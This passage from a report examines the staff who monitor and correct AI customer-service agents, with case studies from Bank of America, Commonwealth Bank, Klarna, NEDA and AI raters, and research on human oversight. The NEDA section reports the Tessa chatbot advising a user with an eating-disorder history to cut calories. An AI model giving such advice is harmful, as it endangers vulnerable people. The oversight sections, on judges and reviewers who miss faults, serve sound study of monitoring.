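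Traffic does have an indirect effect. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations affects one customer a month at the shop, so staff may reasonably leave it alone. With ten times the traffic, it would affect ten customers a month and might be worth fixing.

The table compares the shop's current workload with its workload at ten times the traffic. It assumes that staff make 40 corrections a month and spend six hours on each, including tests.

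| Task | Hours a month now | Hours at ten times the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs, at 80% containment | 33,300 | 333,000 |
| Reading a random sample of 400 | 33 | 33 |
| Reading every flag from the judge | 910 | 9,100 |
| Making 40 corrections | 240 | 240 |

If each person works 120 hours a month, the last three tasks need about 10 operations staff now and 78 after the growth. Nearly all the extra people would be reading flags. If reviewers read only 1,000 flags a month, three people could do all three tasks before or after the growth.

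### Erica's 75,000 updates

Bank of America has published figures on its consumer assistant, Erica, since launching it in 2018, providing a rare long-run record of how corrections grow. In April 2024, the bank's *B of A’s Erica Surpasses 2 Billion Interactions* (2024) reported that its data science team had made more than 50,000 updates. The bank's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) put the total at over 75,000 in August 2025, when Erica passed 3 billion interactions.

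| Period | Updates | Interactions | Updates per million interactions | Updates per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to April 2024 | 50,000 | 2 billion | 25 | about 700 |
| April 2024 to August 2025 | 25,000 | 1 billion | 25 | about 1,500 |

The number of updates per month and the number of interactions both roughly doubled. At first sight, this contradicts the idea that corrections depend on what an agent covers. It also fits badly with a chatbot supplier's claim to Dada and colleagues in 2022 that a chatbot needs minimal maintenance once a firm has paid to develop it.

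But Erica was also covering more subjects as its traffic grew. Fortune's *Bank of America's Moynihan says AI's economic benefit* (2025) reports that Erica could answer 700 questions, up from 200. Nikki Katz, the bank's head of digital, gave Banking Dive two examples of why Erica had needed changes. When the US government created the Paycheck Protection Program during the pandemic, customers began asking about it and Erica had no information on it. Later, the bank had to teach Erica about retirement and wealth products. Both examples involve new subjects, but two examples can't show what caused most of the updates.

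Another explanation is Erica's design. It has had 75,000 updates, more than 100 for each of its 700 responses, so most of the updates probably did not add new answers. American Banker describes Erica as matching customers' words to prepared answers and actions, without a large language model. Katz said staff keep working on the many ways people can ask the same question. More customers will use more phrasings, so this kind of tuning could well grow with traffic. An agent built on a language model needs much less of this tuning, so Erica's ratio is a poor guide for the kettle shop.

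The ratio is also less reliable than it looks. The bank published round minimum figures to mark milestones, so the exact match at 25 may be a coincidence. Its interaction counts also include the "insights" that Erica sends customers unprompted, such as a warning that a subscription will cost more. These made up 1.2 billion of the first 2 billion interactions, so the bank made about 62 updates per million customer questions.

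Bank of America has not explained what counts as an update to Erica or how many people make them. An update might add one phrase or a whole set of retirement products. If one person can make five a day, about 15 people could make 1,500 a month. If each update takes two days' work, the same number would take more than 140 people. American Banker reports that the bank hired linguists with doctorates to work with developers and designers on Erica, and added legal, risk and compliance staff, but does not say how large the team is. The bank would not disclose what Erica costs.

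Erica has kept growing. Bank of America's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports that 20.6 million people used it nearly 700 million times in 2025. By October 2026 the bank had counted 3.8 billion interactions since launch and was adding nearly 200 million a quarter. At the old ratio of updates to interactions, it would have made about 95,000 updates by then, but its October fact sheet gives no new count of updates.

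The old ratio may no longer hold, because the bank built a second version of Erica's underlying platform in 2025. Lazzaro (2026) reports in *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* that the platform lets staff replace models over time and reuse the same security and safeguards in several products. Before choosing this approach, the bank let its divisions try about 15 projects without the shared platform and found they were repeating one another's work. A shared platform should reduce the upkeep that each new product adds, but every product still needs its own answers. The version of Erica for the bank's employees, for example, has about 614 workflows.

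### The claim that Erica does the work of 11,000 people

At Bank of America's investor day in November 2025, Holly O'Neill, who runs its consumer business, said that the 2 million daily interactions with its assistant, Erica, were equivalent to the work of about 11,000 people. Banking Dive's report of the claim does not explain how the figure was calculated. It equates to about 180 interactions per person per day, or one every 2.6 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

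That is a plausible pace for giving out account numbers, but the claim assumes that a person would otherwise have handled every interaction. In Fox Business' *Bank of America CEO*, Brian Moynihan, the chief executive, likewise said each interaction would have been a phone call, a branch visit or something else. But about 60% of customers' use of Erica starts on a page of insights and notifications, according to American Banker. Few customers would have phoned each month to ask for a list of their subscriptions. If only the 40% that starts with a typed question replaced human work, the same arithmetic would give about 4,400 people.

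The bank's consumer division shrank from 101,000 people in 2011 to 55,000 in 2025, but these figures don't isolate Erica's effect, because the period began seven years before its launch and customers were moving to online banking throughout. Counts of calls are better evidence. Calls to the bank's internal help desk fell by 55% after employees got their own version of Erica, and the bank attributes the drop directly to the software. A full account would also subtract the people who maintain Erica, which O'Neill's figure does not appear to do.

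### Published ratios and the tasks AI has taken over

Firms rarely publish how many operations staff they have for a given number of conversations. Bank of America has 18,000 customer service representatives, and its virtual assistant, Erica, handles nearly 200 million interactions a quarter, or about 11,000 per representative. But those representatives also serve customers who never used Erica, and the ratio leaves out the staff who update the assistant.

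In a pilot at the rental company Airbnb, described in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, 40 representatives used AI-suggested replies while serving customers, and marked which suggestion was better, whether they had used it, and which documents were relevant or missing. Each reviewed about 11 cases a day, and together they covered more than 5,000. They handled as much customer work as colleagues who did no reviewing. At that rate, 40 people could review about 9,000 cases in a month of 21 working days without any new hires. The representatives had hours to reply to each message, so a phone team with seconds between calls could not expect to review as many cases.

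Airbnb used to need three months to update its models from reviewers' notes, and the new system cut this to weeks. Part of the gain came from having an AI model do some of the checking. It removed unreliable examples before training, including about a third of those meant for the model that writes replies. People still had to identify missing information, and did it better during the conversation than afterwards. Reviewers' agreement with representatives' notes on missing information was 76.5% when the representatives made them immediately and 63.9% when they made them later.

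AI tools now do part of nearly every task in the cycle, including flagging conversations, diagnosing failures, drafting fixes and simulating customers in tests. Bank of America has been testing generative AI on Ask Merrill's answers, for example to condense a six-page guide to handling a dead client's account. A person reviews and approves each answer.

AI drafting shortens each correction, but someone still has to read every draft. An approver who spent one minute on each of Ask Merrill's 10,000 answers would finish in 167 hours, but a minute is too short to check a summary properly against six pages.

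## What happened when firms cut the staff

Some firms have cut whole jobs as well as saving minutes on each task. Most of the people who lost their jobs were representatives, though some had also written, tested or rated what the AI said.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it no longer needed 45 roles in its Customer Service Direct team because, it claimed, a new AI "voice bot" had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The cut would have removed about 2% of the bank's contact-centre staff, who numbered about 2,400 according to Information Age.

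Even if the claim was accurate, it was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls a week take about 333 hours. If a representative spends 120 hours a month with customers, or about 28 a week, those calls would occupy about 12 people. They would have had to last about 37 minutes each to occupy 45 people. The comparison is rough because not everyone in the group answered phones.

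The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* gives the staff's side. Members told the union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union complained that the bank would not be open about its call volumes and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations", that the roles were not redundant, and that it had apologised to the employees. The employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

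It is still unclear whether the voice bot worked. Finding out would require the bank's call records. Suppose the bot took 2,000 calls a week away from representatives while other causes, such as a new fee or a wave of fraud, added 3,000. Then the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls and the union's claim that calls were rising would both be true. Either way, the bank made a mistake by planning staffing around the calls the bot removed instead of the calls that were left. Waits rise sharply when a team is close to full capacity, so representatives noticed the shortage almost at once, and the bank changed its mind within weeks.

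### Kathryn Sullivan and the Bumblebee chatbot

One of the 45 was Kathryn Sullivan, who was 63 and had worked at the bank for 25 years. She had spent the past few years working on Bumblebee, a chatbot that answered customers' messages and was separate from the voice bot. Rose's *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* reports that she developed its scripts and tested its responses. This was the work of a conversation designer, though she didn't have that title. She had expected the bank to move her to another role when the work was finished.

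In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, Sullivan says she was excited about the chatbot because she thought it would take over menial tasks and let her give better service. She and her colleagues worried more about the bank moving their jobs overseas, and never expected the chatbot to handle a whole conversation by itself.

At the bank's annual general meeting, she told its leaders that some of the jobs they had offered back were not the ones people had lost. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, said the bank had made a mistake. The union describes her as a former employee, so she no longer worked there despite the reversal.

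Newspapers reported this as the story of a woman who trained the AI that replaced her. The bank also treated the scripts and tests as a project with an end date. That matters to anyone who runs a chatbot, because someone who has spent years writing its answers knows the reason for each one. The public accounts do not cover who took over Bumblebee's scripts or whether its answers got worse, so there is no measured result for this part of the cut.

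### Klarna's 700 representatives

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna launched a customer-service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Klarna soon announced that the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives, and shares in the outsourcing company Teleperformance (now TP) fell in response.

Klarna bought those representatives' work from outside suppliers instead of employing them, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. It had typically needed about 3,000 of them and now needed a little over 2,000. He expected to save $40 million that year, the difference between the budget for these suppliers and what Klarna now planned to spend.

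People often confuse this change with two others at Klarna. In 2022 the company laid off around 800 of its own employees, but Siemiatkowski said that none of them worked in customer service and that the layoffs were unrelated to the chatbot, which launched two years later. Klarna also stopped replacing most employees who left. Klarna (2026) reports that its headcount fell by 49% from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025 and that revenue per employee rose to $1.24 million. Neither figure is a good measure of cuts in customer service, because outsourced representatives do not count as employees.

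Accounts differ on whether anyone lost a job because of the chatbot. According to the trade news site Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski said in early 2026 that nobody had, because the suppliers moved the representatives to other clients. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the site that Klarna had laid off representatives with valuable knowledge of the company. Klarna could stop using the representatives without formally dismissing anyone, and only the suppliers would know where they went next.

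### Klarna's return to human service

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, which California's AB 1609 will soon require of many large firms. Klarna had begun a trial in which representatives worked remotely and chose their own hours. He hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced representatives Klarna still used.

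The trial involved two people. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that their pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), and that Klarna said it was "very much still AI-first" and would not otherwise replace people who left. A week after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski complained that the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He told Kantrowitz (2025, *Klarna CEO*) that the chatbot was handling 1.3 million requests a month, equal to the work of about 800 people, and was now taking on harder ones, such as explaining why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service.

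The comparison with 800 people is plausible, but it depends on how many chats a representative can handle at once. Klarna said representatives took 11 minutes on average to resolve a chat. At that rate, 1.3 million chats would take about 238,000 hours, or nearly 300 hours a month for each of 800 people. Someone who spends 120 hours a month with customers would have to handle two or three chats at once. Representatives often do this, and Kantrowitz mentions it as a reason customers had to wait for them.

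It is less clear what Siemiatkowski meant by "lower quality". Klarna's own measurements do not show a decline, since it reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with representatives and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. He may partly have meant the outsourced human service, because he also talked about investing in the quality of human support. Average satisfaction could also hide poor service on difficult questions if the chatbot does very well on easy ones. Leggett said that customers complained of generic answers and that the chatbot struggled with complicated problems. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. Klarna has not published separate figures for easy and hard requests, which could show whether the chatbot does worse on the hard ones.

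By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 representatives and had saved $60 million. Over the same period, the company's spending on customer service and operations rose.

| Period | Work done by the chatbot, according to Klarna | Savings, according to Klarna | Customer service and operations, cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 700 representatives | $40 million expected that year | |
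| Third quarter of 2024 | | | $42 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 800 representatives | | $51 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 853 representatives | $60 million | $50 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | | | $58 million |

Klarna could have saved money even as its spending rose, because it was growing fast. If it calculated the $60 million as it had the $40 million, the figure is the difference between what it spent and what it would otherwise have spent. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, spending on service and operations rose by 19% while active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. That spending also covers operations other than customer service, so the drop isn't enough to confirm the $60 million.

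User growth could also explain the rise from 700 to 853, an increase of 22% in under two years. The number of users grew by more than that in a single year, and more customers ask more questions, so the chatbot could have done the work of more representatives without improving.

In 2026 Klarna was still pursuing both parts of its plan. Siemiatkowski described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as a "VIP experience". Klarna was recruiting its own customers as flexible representatives, and he said satisfaction with them was "through the roof", though he gave no number. Fortune (2026) reports that he also expected the company's workforce to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. Spending on service and operations rose another 14% year on year in the latest quarterly results (Klarna, 2026). Klarna had therefore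 kept its chatbot, contrary to what many headlines implied, but decided that it had economised too much on the people behind it.

### NEDA's helpline and Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, had run a helpline for more than 20 years, with tens of thousands of users each year. In March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the helpline would close and that NEDA would make more use of automated help, including a chatbot called Tessa. NEDA said it was closing the helpline because calls were increasing, waits were getting longer, and relying largely on volunteers exposed it to legal liability (Fortune, 2023). Helpline workers had recently unionised, and former workers called the closure anti-union, which NEDA denied.

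Psychologists originally designed Tessa, with NEDA's funding, to teach people how to avoid developing an eating disorder, not to replace the helpline. It could give only replies that the psychologists had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the project, said the team chose this design because AI was not ready for such vulnerable users.

The developers had also spent six months reading up to 52,000 comments from about 2,400 users of their chatbot, Tessa, according to their own account, published in 2022. They looked for replies that did not fit what the user had said, discussed them as a team and wrote new ones. The most common problem was that Tessa failed to interpret unexpected messages. That could make its replies unhelpful, but the team had written every sentence it sent.

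Tessa launched on NEDA's website in February 2022, Futurism reports. Later that year Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson says nobody told NEDA about it and that the charity would have refused.

After that, most warnings seem to have come from people outside both organisations. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes three of them.

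- In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Somebody soon removed the wording. Rauws says it was a prewritten reply, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it.
- In early 2023, according to Rauws, NEDA told Cass about an unsuitable answer from the new feature and Cass dealt with it at once. Thompson says she does not know which answer he means.
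- In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa after hearing about the helpline. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned.

NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. According to WMAR, Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's designers, concluded from reading that one conversation that AI had added advice that was not in the original program. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Cass or NEDA had asked the designers to keep reading conversations after the upgrade.

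In a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, Thompson defended NEDA's record by saying that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that the charity "hadn't seen anything like that". She also said Cass had reported that malicious users or bots might have been attacking the chatbot. But the number of users is reassuring only if somebody read Tessa's replies. Even if reviewers had checked every user's conversation and found no diet advice, the true rate could still have been as high as one user in about 1,760, by the rule of three. Many of the 5,289 may also have used Tessa before the upgrade, when it could not invent answers.

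Tessa's upgrade came months before Thompson announced the helpline's closure, so the closure did not cause the chatbot's bad advice. But it drew attention to Tessa, which led Maxwell to test it, and it left people looking for help with neither service once NEDA withdrew the chatbot. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa had been separate and that NEDA had never meant to suggest a chatbot could offer the same human connection. NEDA still had a screening tool and a map of services, but the accounts include no data on what happened to the people who would have called.

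### Contractors who rated Google's and xAI's chatbots

In August 2025 more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries lost their jobs. They worked through GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi. The Free Press Journal's *Google Lays Off Over 200 Contractors Working On Gemini And AI Overviews*, which relies on a report by the magazine Wired, describes at least two rounds of cuts with little or no warning. When one contractor, Andrew Lauzon, asked why his contract had ended, he was told that the project was "ramping down".

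Some of the workers suspected other reasons for the cuts. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* summarises a Wired report on internal documents about using data from the raters to automate their work. At least two former contractors complained to the US labour regulator that they had lost their jobs for organising and speaking up about conditions.

A month later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, cut about 500 of the 1,500 people on its largest team, which labelled data and taught its chatbot, Grok. According to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, xAI said in an internal email that it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutors", and it announced that it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold. In June 2026 the team still included hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s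 xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether xAI met its target without knowing how many specialists it had at the start.

None of these reports measures how the cuts affected the chatbots. The effect would be hard to isolate because raters' work mostly shapes a later version of the model, which also differs from the previous one in many other ways. An improvement or decline in Gemini or Grok after the cuts would therefore not show whether the raters had been necessary. A developer could test this by training two copies of a small model, one with the generalists' ratings and one without, and having people score both without knowing which was which.

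These contractors also did a different job from a shop's quality reviewers. They helped improve a general model used for millions of purposes, and would not have noticed that one shop's returns policy was out of date.

### How common cuts and rehiring are

Survey results are less dramatic than these cases. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports on the research firm Gartner's survey of 275 customer-service leaders.

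| What the leaders reported | Share of the 275 |
|---|---|
| Moving representatives to other roles within customer service | 71% |
| Having hired specialised staff to support AI | More than half |
| A hiring freeze | 45% |
| Moving representatives to other parts of the business | 39% |
| Having cut representatives because of AI | 21% |
| Planning to rehire within 18 months | 11% |
| Having rehired after earlier cuts | 7% |

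Organisations that cut representatives because of AI cut an average of 16.7% of them over 18 months. Across all 275 organisations, the average cut was about 3.5%. This figure counts small and large firms equally, so it is not an estimate of how many jobs were lost. It also leaves out firms that reduced their numbers by not replacing people who left, as many of those with hiring freezes presumably did.

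The share of firms making cuts has barely moved. Gartner (2025) found that 20% of 321 leaders had cut representatives because of AI by October 2025, and a one-point difference could easily be chance in samples of this size. In that survey, 55% said their staffing was stable even though they were serving more customers. The share was higher when plans were included. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% had made layoffs because of AI or planned to make them by the end of March 2027, and that 85% were giving representatives wider responsibilities.

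Gartner has predicted that half of the companies that cut customer-service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. When Gartner (2026) restated its case in February, its analyst Emily Potosky argued that AI was not mature enough to replace representatives' expertise and judgement. The later survey gives the forecast some support. If every firm that had rehired had earlier cut staff because of AI, then a third of the firms that made such cuts had already rehired. But that would be only about 19 of 58 firms, and the published figures do not show whether the two groups overlap completely or how many people each firm rehired.

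The recruitment company Robert Half found a similar share when it asked hiring managers in the United States and Canada about roles they had cut mainly because of AI. Just under one in three had later hired for the same or a similar position. The most common reasons were that AI had needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, and that the firms still needed people who could manage relationships and knew how the organisation worked, according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). The survey covered many kinds of job, not just customer service. A manager who cut ten roles and refilled one would presumably count the same as one who refilled all ten. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in the result.

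Experts interviewed by Bussewitz (2026) in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* also pointed to unwritten knowledge. They said that companies often fail to document their procedures and overlook work that is not in anyone's job description. At T-Tech, some of the representatives' claims rested on rules that nobody had written down. An AI agent cannot follow such rules, and once the representatives have left, the firm may not know the rules existed.

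### Firms that report better service

Some firms that rely on AI do not regret it. Lunar, a Danish online bank, says that 80% of customer sessions now end without the customer reaching a person. Its technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, says in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that 70% of those sessions get the top satisfaction rating in the bank's own measurements, a higher share than when people answered everything.

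The 80% is a containment rate, so it does not measure how many problems the AI solved. Comparing the ratings also favors the AI, because representatives used to handle every question and the AI keeps only those it can finish. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that representatives earned the top rating on 75% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Their overall score would be 68%. An AI that handled only the easy questions and scored 70% would seem better, even though representatives scored 75% on those questions. Lunar may well have improved its service, but it would need to compare ratings on similar questions to prove it.

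Lunar is also weak evidence about the effects of cutting staff. Jensen presents AI as a way to free people for harder cases, and people still check areas such as money laundering. The bank puts its effort into continually updating the AI's reference material rather than training its own models, so its good ratings depend on the kind of maintenance that a firm might be tempted to cut.

T-Tech's side-by-side trial, which counted how many customers came back, is more convincing, but it tested a better agent, not a smaller staff.

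Salesforce made a much larger cut than Commonwealth Bank. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that it had reduced its support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, and credited AI agents that had handled millions of conversations, according to Customer Experience Dive. To judge the cut, customers and investors would also need to know how many of those conversations solved the problem, and how that compared with the year before.

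Reversals are more likely to make the news than cuts that succeed. Suppose 100 firms cut representatives and 30 come to regret it. If newspapers report half of those 30 cases but only one in 20 of the successes, readers will hear of 15 failures and three or four successes, and may conclude that such cuts nearly always fail. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes tests for employers, told Bussewitz that firms do not always announce their reversals, partly because shareholders may have liked the original cuts. A union took Commonwealth Bank to a tribunal, and Klarna's chief executive talks freely to reporters. A firm without such a union or chief executive could rehire a few dozen people without outsiders noticing. The well-known cases therefore show how a cut can go wrong, but they are not a good basis for estimating how often cuts fail.

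### Cutting the people who watch the AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns representatives. Gartner's surveys cover cuts to "human agents", and their findings on operations staff are mostly about hiring. In October 2025, 42% of organisations were recruiting for new AI roles, and by the 2026 survey more than half had hired AI specialists. Many firms seem to be adding people to look after the AI while they freeze or shrink the teams that answer customers. Brooks Holtom, a management professor quoted by Bussewitz, suggests that workers invited back after a cut could offer to audit the chatbot's conversations and recommend improvements.

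Sullivan is the only designer in these cases whose job loss is publicly documented, and the record doesn't cover what happened after she left. The rating contractors are the closest to reviewers, and there are no measurements from after their dismissal. Robert Half's respondents said AI had needed more checking than they expected. This suggests that some firms had too few people monitoring it, but doesn't show what went wrong in the meantime.

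One reason for the gap is that firms can easily cut this work without announcing it. If a representative spends five hours a week reviewing transcripts, a manager can reassign those hours to serving customers. The headcount stays the same, so a survey of layoffs would not show the cut.

The damage from cutting reviewers also takes longer to appear. Customers wait longer the same day if a firm has too few representatives, but a shortage of reviewers has no effect until the agent next goes wrong, and even then the summary figures may look healthy. At the kettle shop, a reviewer caught the outdated 30-day rule after it had affected about 240 customers. If the shop had cut its reviewers in September and heard about the fault only from a consumer group three months after the rule changed, about 1,800 customers would have been affected. The containment rate could have held steady or risen during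 that time, and the shop would have paid less in refunds.

A manager could reasonably conclude from those figures that the cut had worked. To check, the shop would have to record when each fault began as well as when somebody found it, and compare the delay before and after the reviewers left. It would also need someone to keep reading a random sample of conversations, because faults that nobody finds don't get recorded.

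## Testing whether the work is real oversight

Oversight requires people to notice that a system is going wrong, understand the problem, and stop or change the system in time. If the kettle shop rehired its reviewers, they would notice an outdated rule sooner, but that would not be oversight if they had no way to stop the wrong refusals. A firm needs more specific questions to decide whether a particular job provides oversight.

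### Six conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combined work from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to supply most of them. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things:

- *Causal power*: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a reporting form that nobody reads.
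- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would do.
- *Self-control*: they can choose an action and carry it out. An exhausted person may fail, as may someone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

A reviewer who reads the refusal of the kettle refund needs the returns policy in force that day, a way to stop further refusals, enough energy late in a shift to spot the contradiction, and the willingness to report a colleague's mistake. All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on what is at stake.

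Two more conditions matter in customer service: *time to act* and *independence from sales targets*. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure and conflicting roles as things that weaken the original four conditions. Checking the two separately is useful because a firm can do so without guessing what its staff know or want.

How long an overseer has to correct a mistake depends on the harm it could do. The shop can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late, but it cannot undo an injury to a customer who follows advice to repair a kettle while it is plugged in. Overseers should be independent of savings targets as well as sales targets, because a manager whose bonus rises with the containment rate (the share of conversations the AI handles without passing them to a person) has a reason to leave wrong refusals uncorrected.

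### Bainbridge: why watching a reliable machine is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that people could do this kind of job at all. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) was about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable, yet they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

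Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over from the computer is also hard because operators lose skills they no longer practise and need time to learn what the plant is doing. Operators in manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. If the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person cannot reliably judge which of its decisions to accept, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

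The shop's model judge is an alarm of this kind, and it misses 100 serious faults a month. A representative who receives an angry customer halfway through a conversation has to take over without the half-hour of preparation. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later recruits would not have. A firm whose reviewers all used to answer customers may face the same problem when those reviewers leave.

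Her argument applies less well to people who read finished transcripts, because they can pause, look up the policy and take a break without missing anything. Firms also adopt AI customer-service agents because they are cheaper and always available, not only because they make better decisions, and a person with the right policy can often see that a refusal was wrong. Someone who monitors live calls can often see this too, but can't pause, look up the policy or take a break without missing part of a call.

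Bainbridge proposed remedies including alarms that monitor other alarms, regular hands-on work, practice on simulators, and systems that fail in obvious ways. At the shop, designers and reviewers could spend a few hours a month answering customers. The shop could also plant transcripts with known faults among those reviewers read. If reviewers found 30 out of 50, their estimated catch rate would be 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted transcripts avoid this problem because they don't change the live agent, as long as reviewers know that some transcripts are tests.

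Better-designed jobs may also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops and research into job design, suggests that overseers who find their work motivating are more likely to have intentions that suit their role.

### Elish: people blamed for what they could not control

A firm can also appoint an overseer who mainly serves to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

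One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the filter problem that began the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that blaming them diverted attention from the people who designed the control room and neglected the maintenance.

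Suppose the shop required a representative to approve every refusal of a refund, and she had 500 to approve in an eight-hour shift. She would have less than a minute for each and might not see the current policy. If a newspaper then reported a wrong refusal, the shop could truthfully say that a person had approved it.

The conditions for effective oversight offer a partial answer. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The representative lacked the knowledge she needed, so she was not responsible for the error, and anyone who examined her job beforehand could have seen this. Overseers may sense this themselves. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected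 to the crash than those who had one.

The law can also hold the company responsible for what its chatbot says, as a tribunal did when Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt. But that ruling concerned compensation for a customer. It would not stop a manager from disciplining a representative who had clicked "approve" on a chatbot's misleading answer.

### Green: whether requiring a human makes matters worse

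*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a broader criticism of rules that rely on people to supervise algorithms. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

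Green found two flaws in policies that require a human check on algorithms. First, most research suggested that people could not do what the policies expected. They followed bad advice, overrode good advice, and did not reliably improve when the algorithm's output was explained to them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Second, if the human check does not work, requiring one makes a bad system seem safe and shifts the blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it.

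He therefore proposed *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any human check works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

Green criticises a narrower practice than the one many operations staff carry out. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, as when a representative approves refusals one at a time. His definition excludes the work of a designer who reads a hundred refusals and removes an outdated rule. That work is closer to what Green recommends, which is to repair a faulty algorithm or stop using it.

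Sterz and colleagues also consider the evidence more mixed than Green does. They cite cases in which people caught a system's errors, and warn against rejecting human oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. Green mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. He concedes that better design could help, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. They still disagree about how much such improvements can help, and a firm can settle that question for its own staff only by testing them.

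### How many errors people catch

Such tests matter because many firms depend on people to check their agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

In the experiment closest to reading an agent's replies, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. If the shop's reviewers recognised one fault in three, reading 30,000 random conversations would give them a 63% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one in 10,000, instead of 95%. They would need to read 90,000 to reach 95%.

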